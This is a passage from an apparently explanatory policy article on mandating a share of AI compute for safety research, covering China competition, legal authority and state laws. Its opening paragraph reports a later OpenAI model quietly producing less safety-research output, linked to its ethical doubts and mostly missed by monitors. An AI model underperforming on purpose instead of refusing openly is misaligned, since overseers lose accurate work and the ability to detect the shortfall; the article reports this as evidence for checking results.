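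If output fell in that proportion across all safety research, a 25 percent share of compute would produce about as much research as a 16 percent share would without the problem. An auditor who counted chip hours would not detect the loss, and OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behavior too.

The problem may not be very general, since OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two descriptions. The drop coincided with the later model's ethical doubts about the work, and some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would trouble many people. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. But it didn't find the exact cause of the drop, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning. A mandate would need to check results as well as compute, and publishing the research would at least let other scientists judge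 it.

### Rivals abroad

An American mandate would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and methods. A domestic slowdown could therefore last about a year. The project adds that slower American progress leaves less for Chinese companies to copy or steal, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close.

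Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Under a 15 percent cap, American companies' compute for capability research would still be about 1.35 times China's total compute. But several competing companies would divide that compute, while the Chinese government might combine its country's compute in one project. Parrack considers this objection and the risk that export controls on chips fail.

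Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he expects any adequate slowdown would need an agreement with China.

### Legal authority

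No American agency has clear authority to tell a company how to divide its compute. The AI Futures Project assumes that the federal government would enforce its plan, but says that some of the proposals, and an agency with the power to compel audits, may need approval from Congress. Companies would have trouble agreeing on a division by themselves. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between developers are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is an obstacle, since rivals would be agreeing to limit their own research.

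Gan notes that the existing voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, sets no amount of compute for safety research. In it, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies put their compute disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. A company could also use its framework to promise safety a share of its compute, but it could lower the share later, and the maximum fine for breaking the promise is $1 million, which Anthropic spent on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to make the disclosures in financial reports instead, where false statements carry more serious penalties, or under a law written for the purpose.

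A state could pass a law setting safety's share of compute unless Congress stopped it. Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The FRONTIER Act's original draft would have blocked the new state disclosure and audit rules that a compute-share mandate needs.
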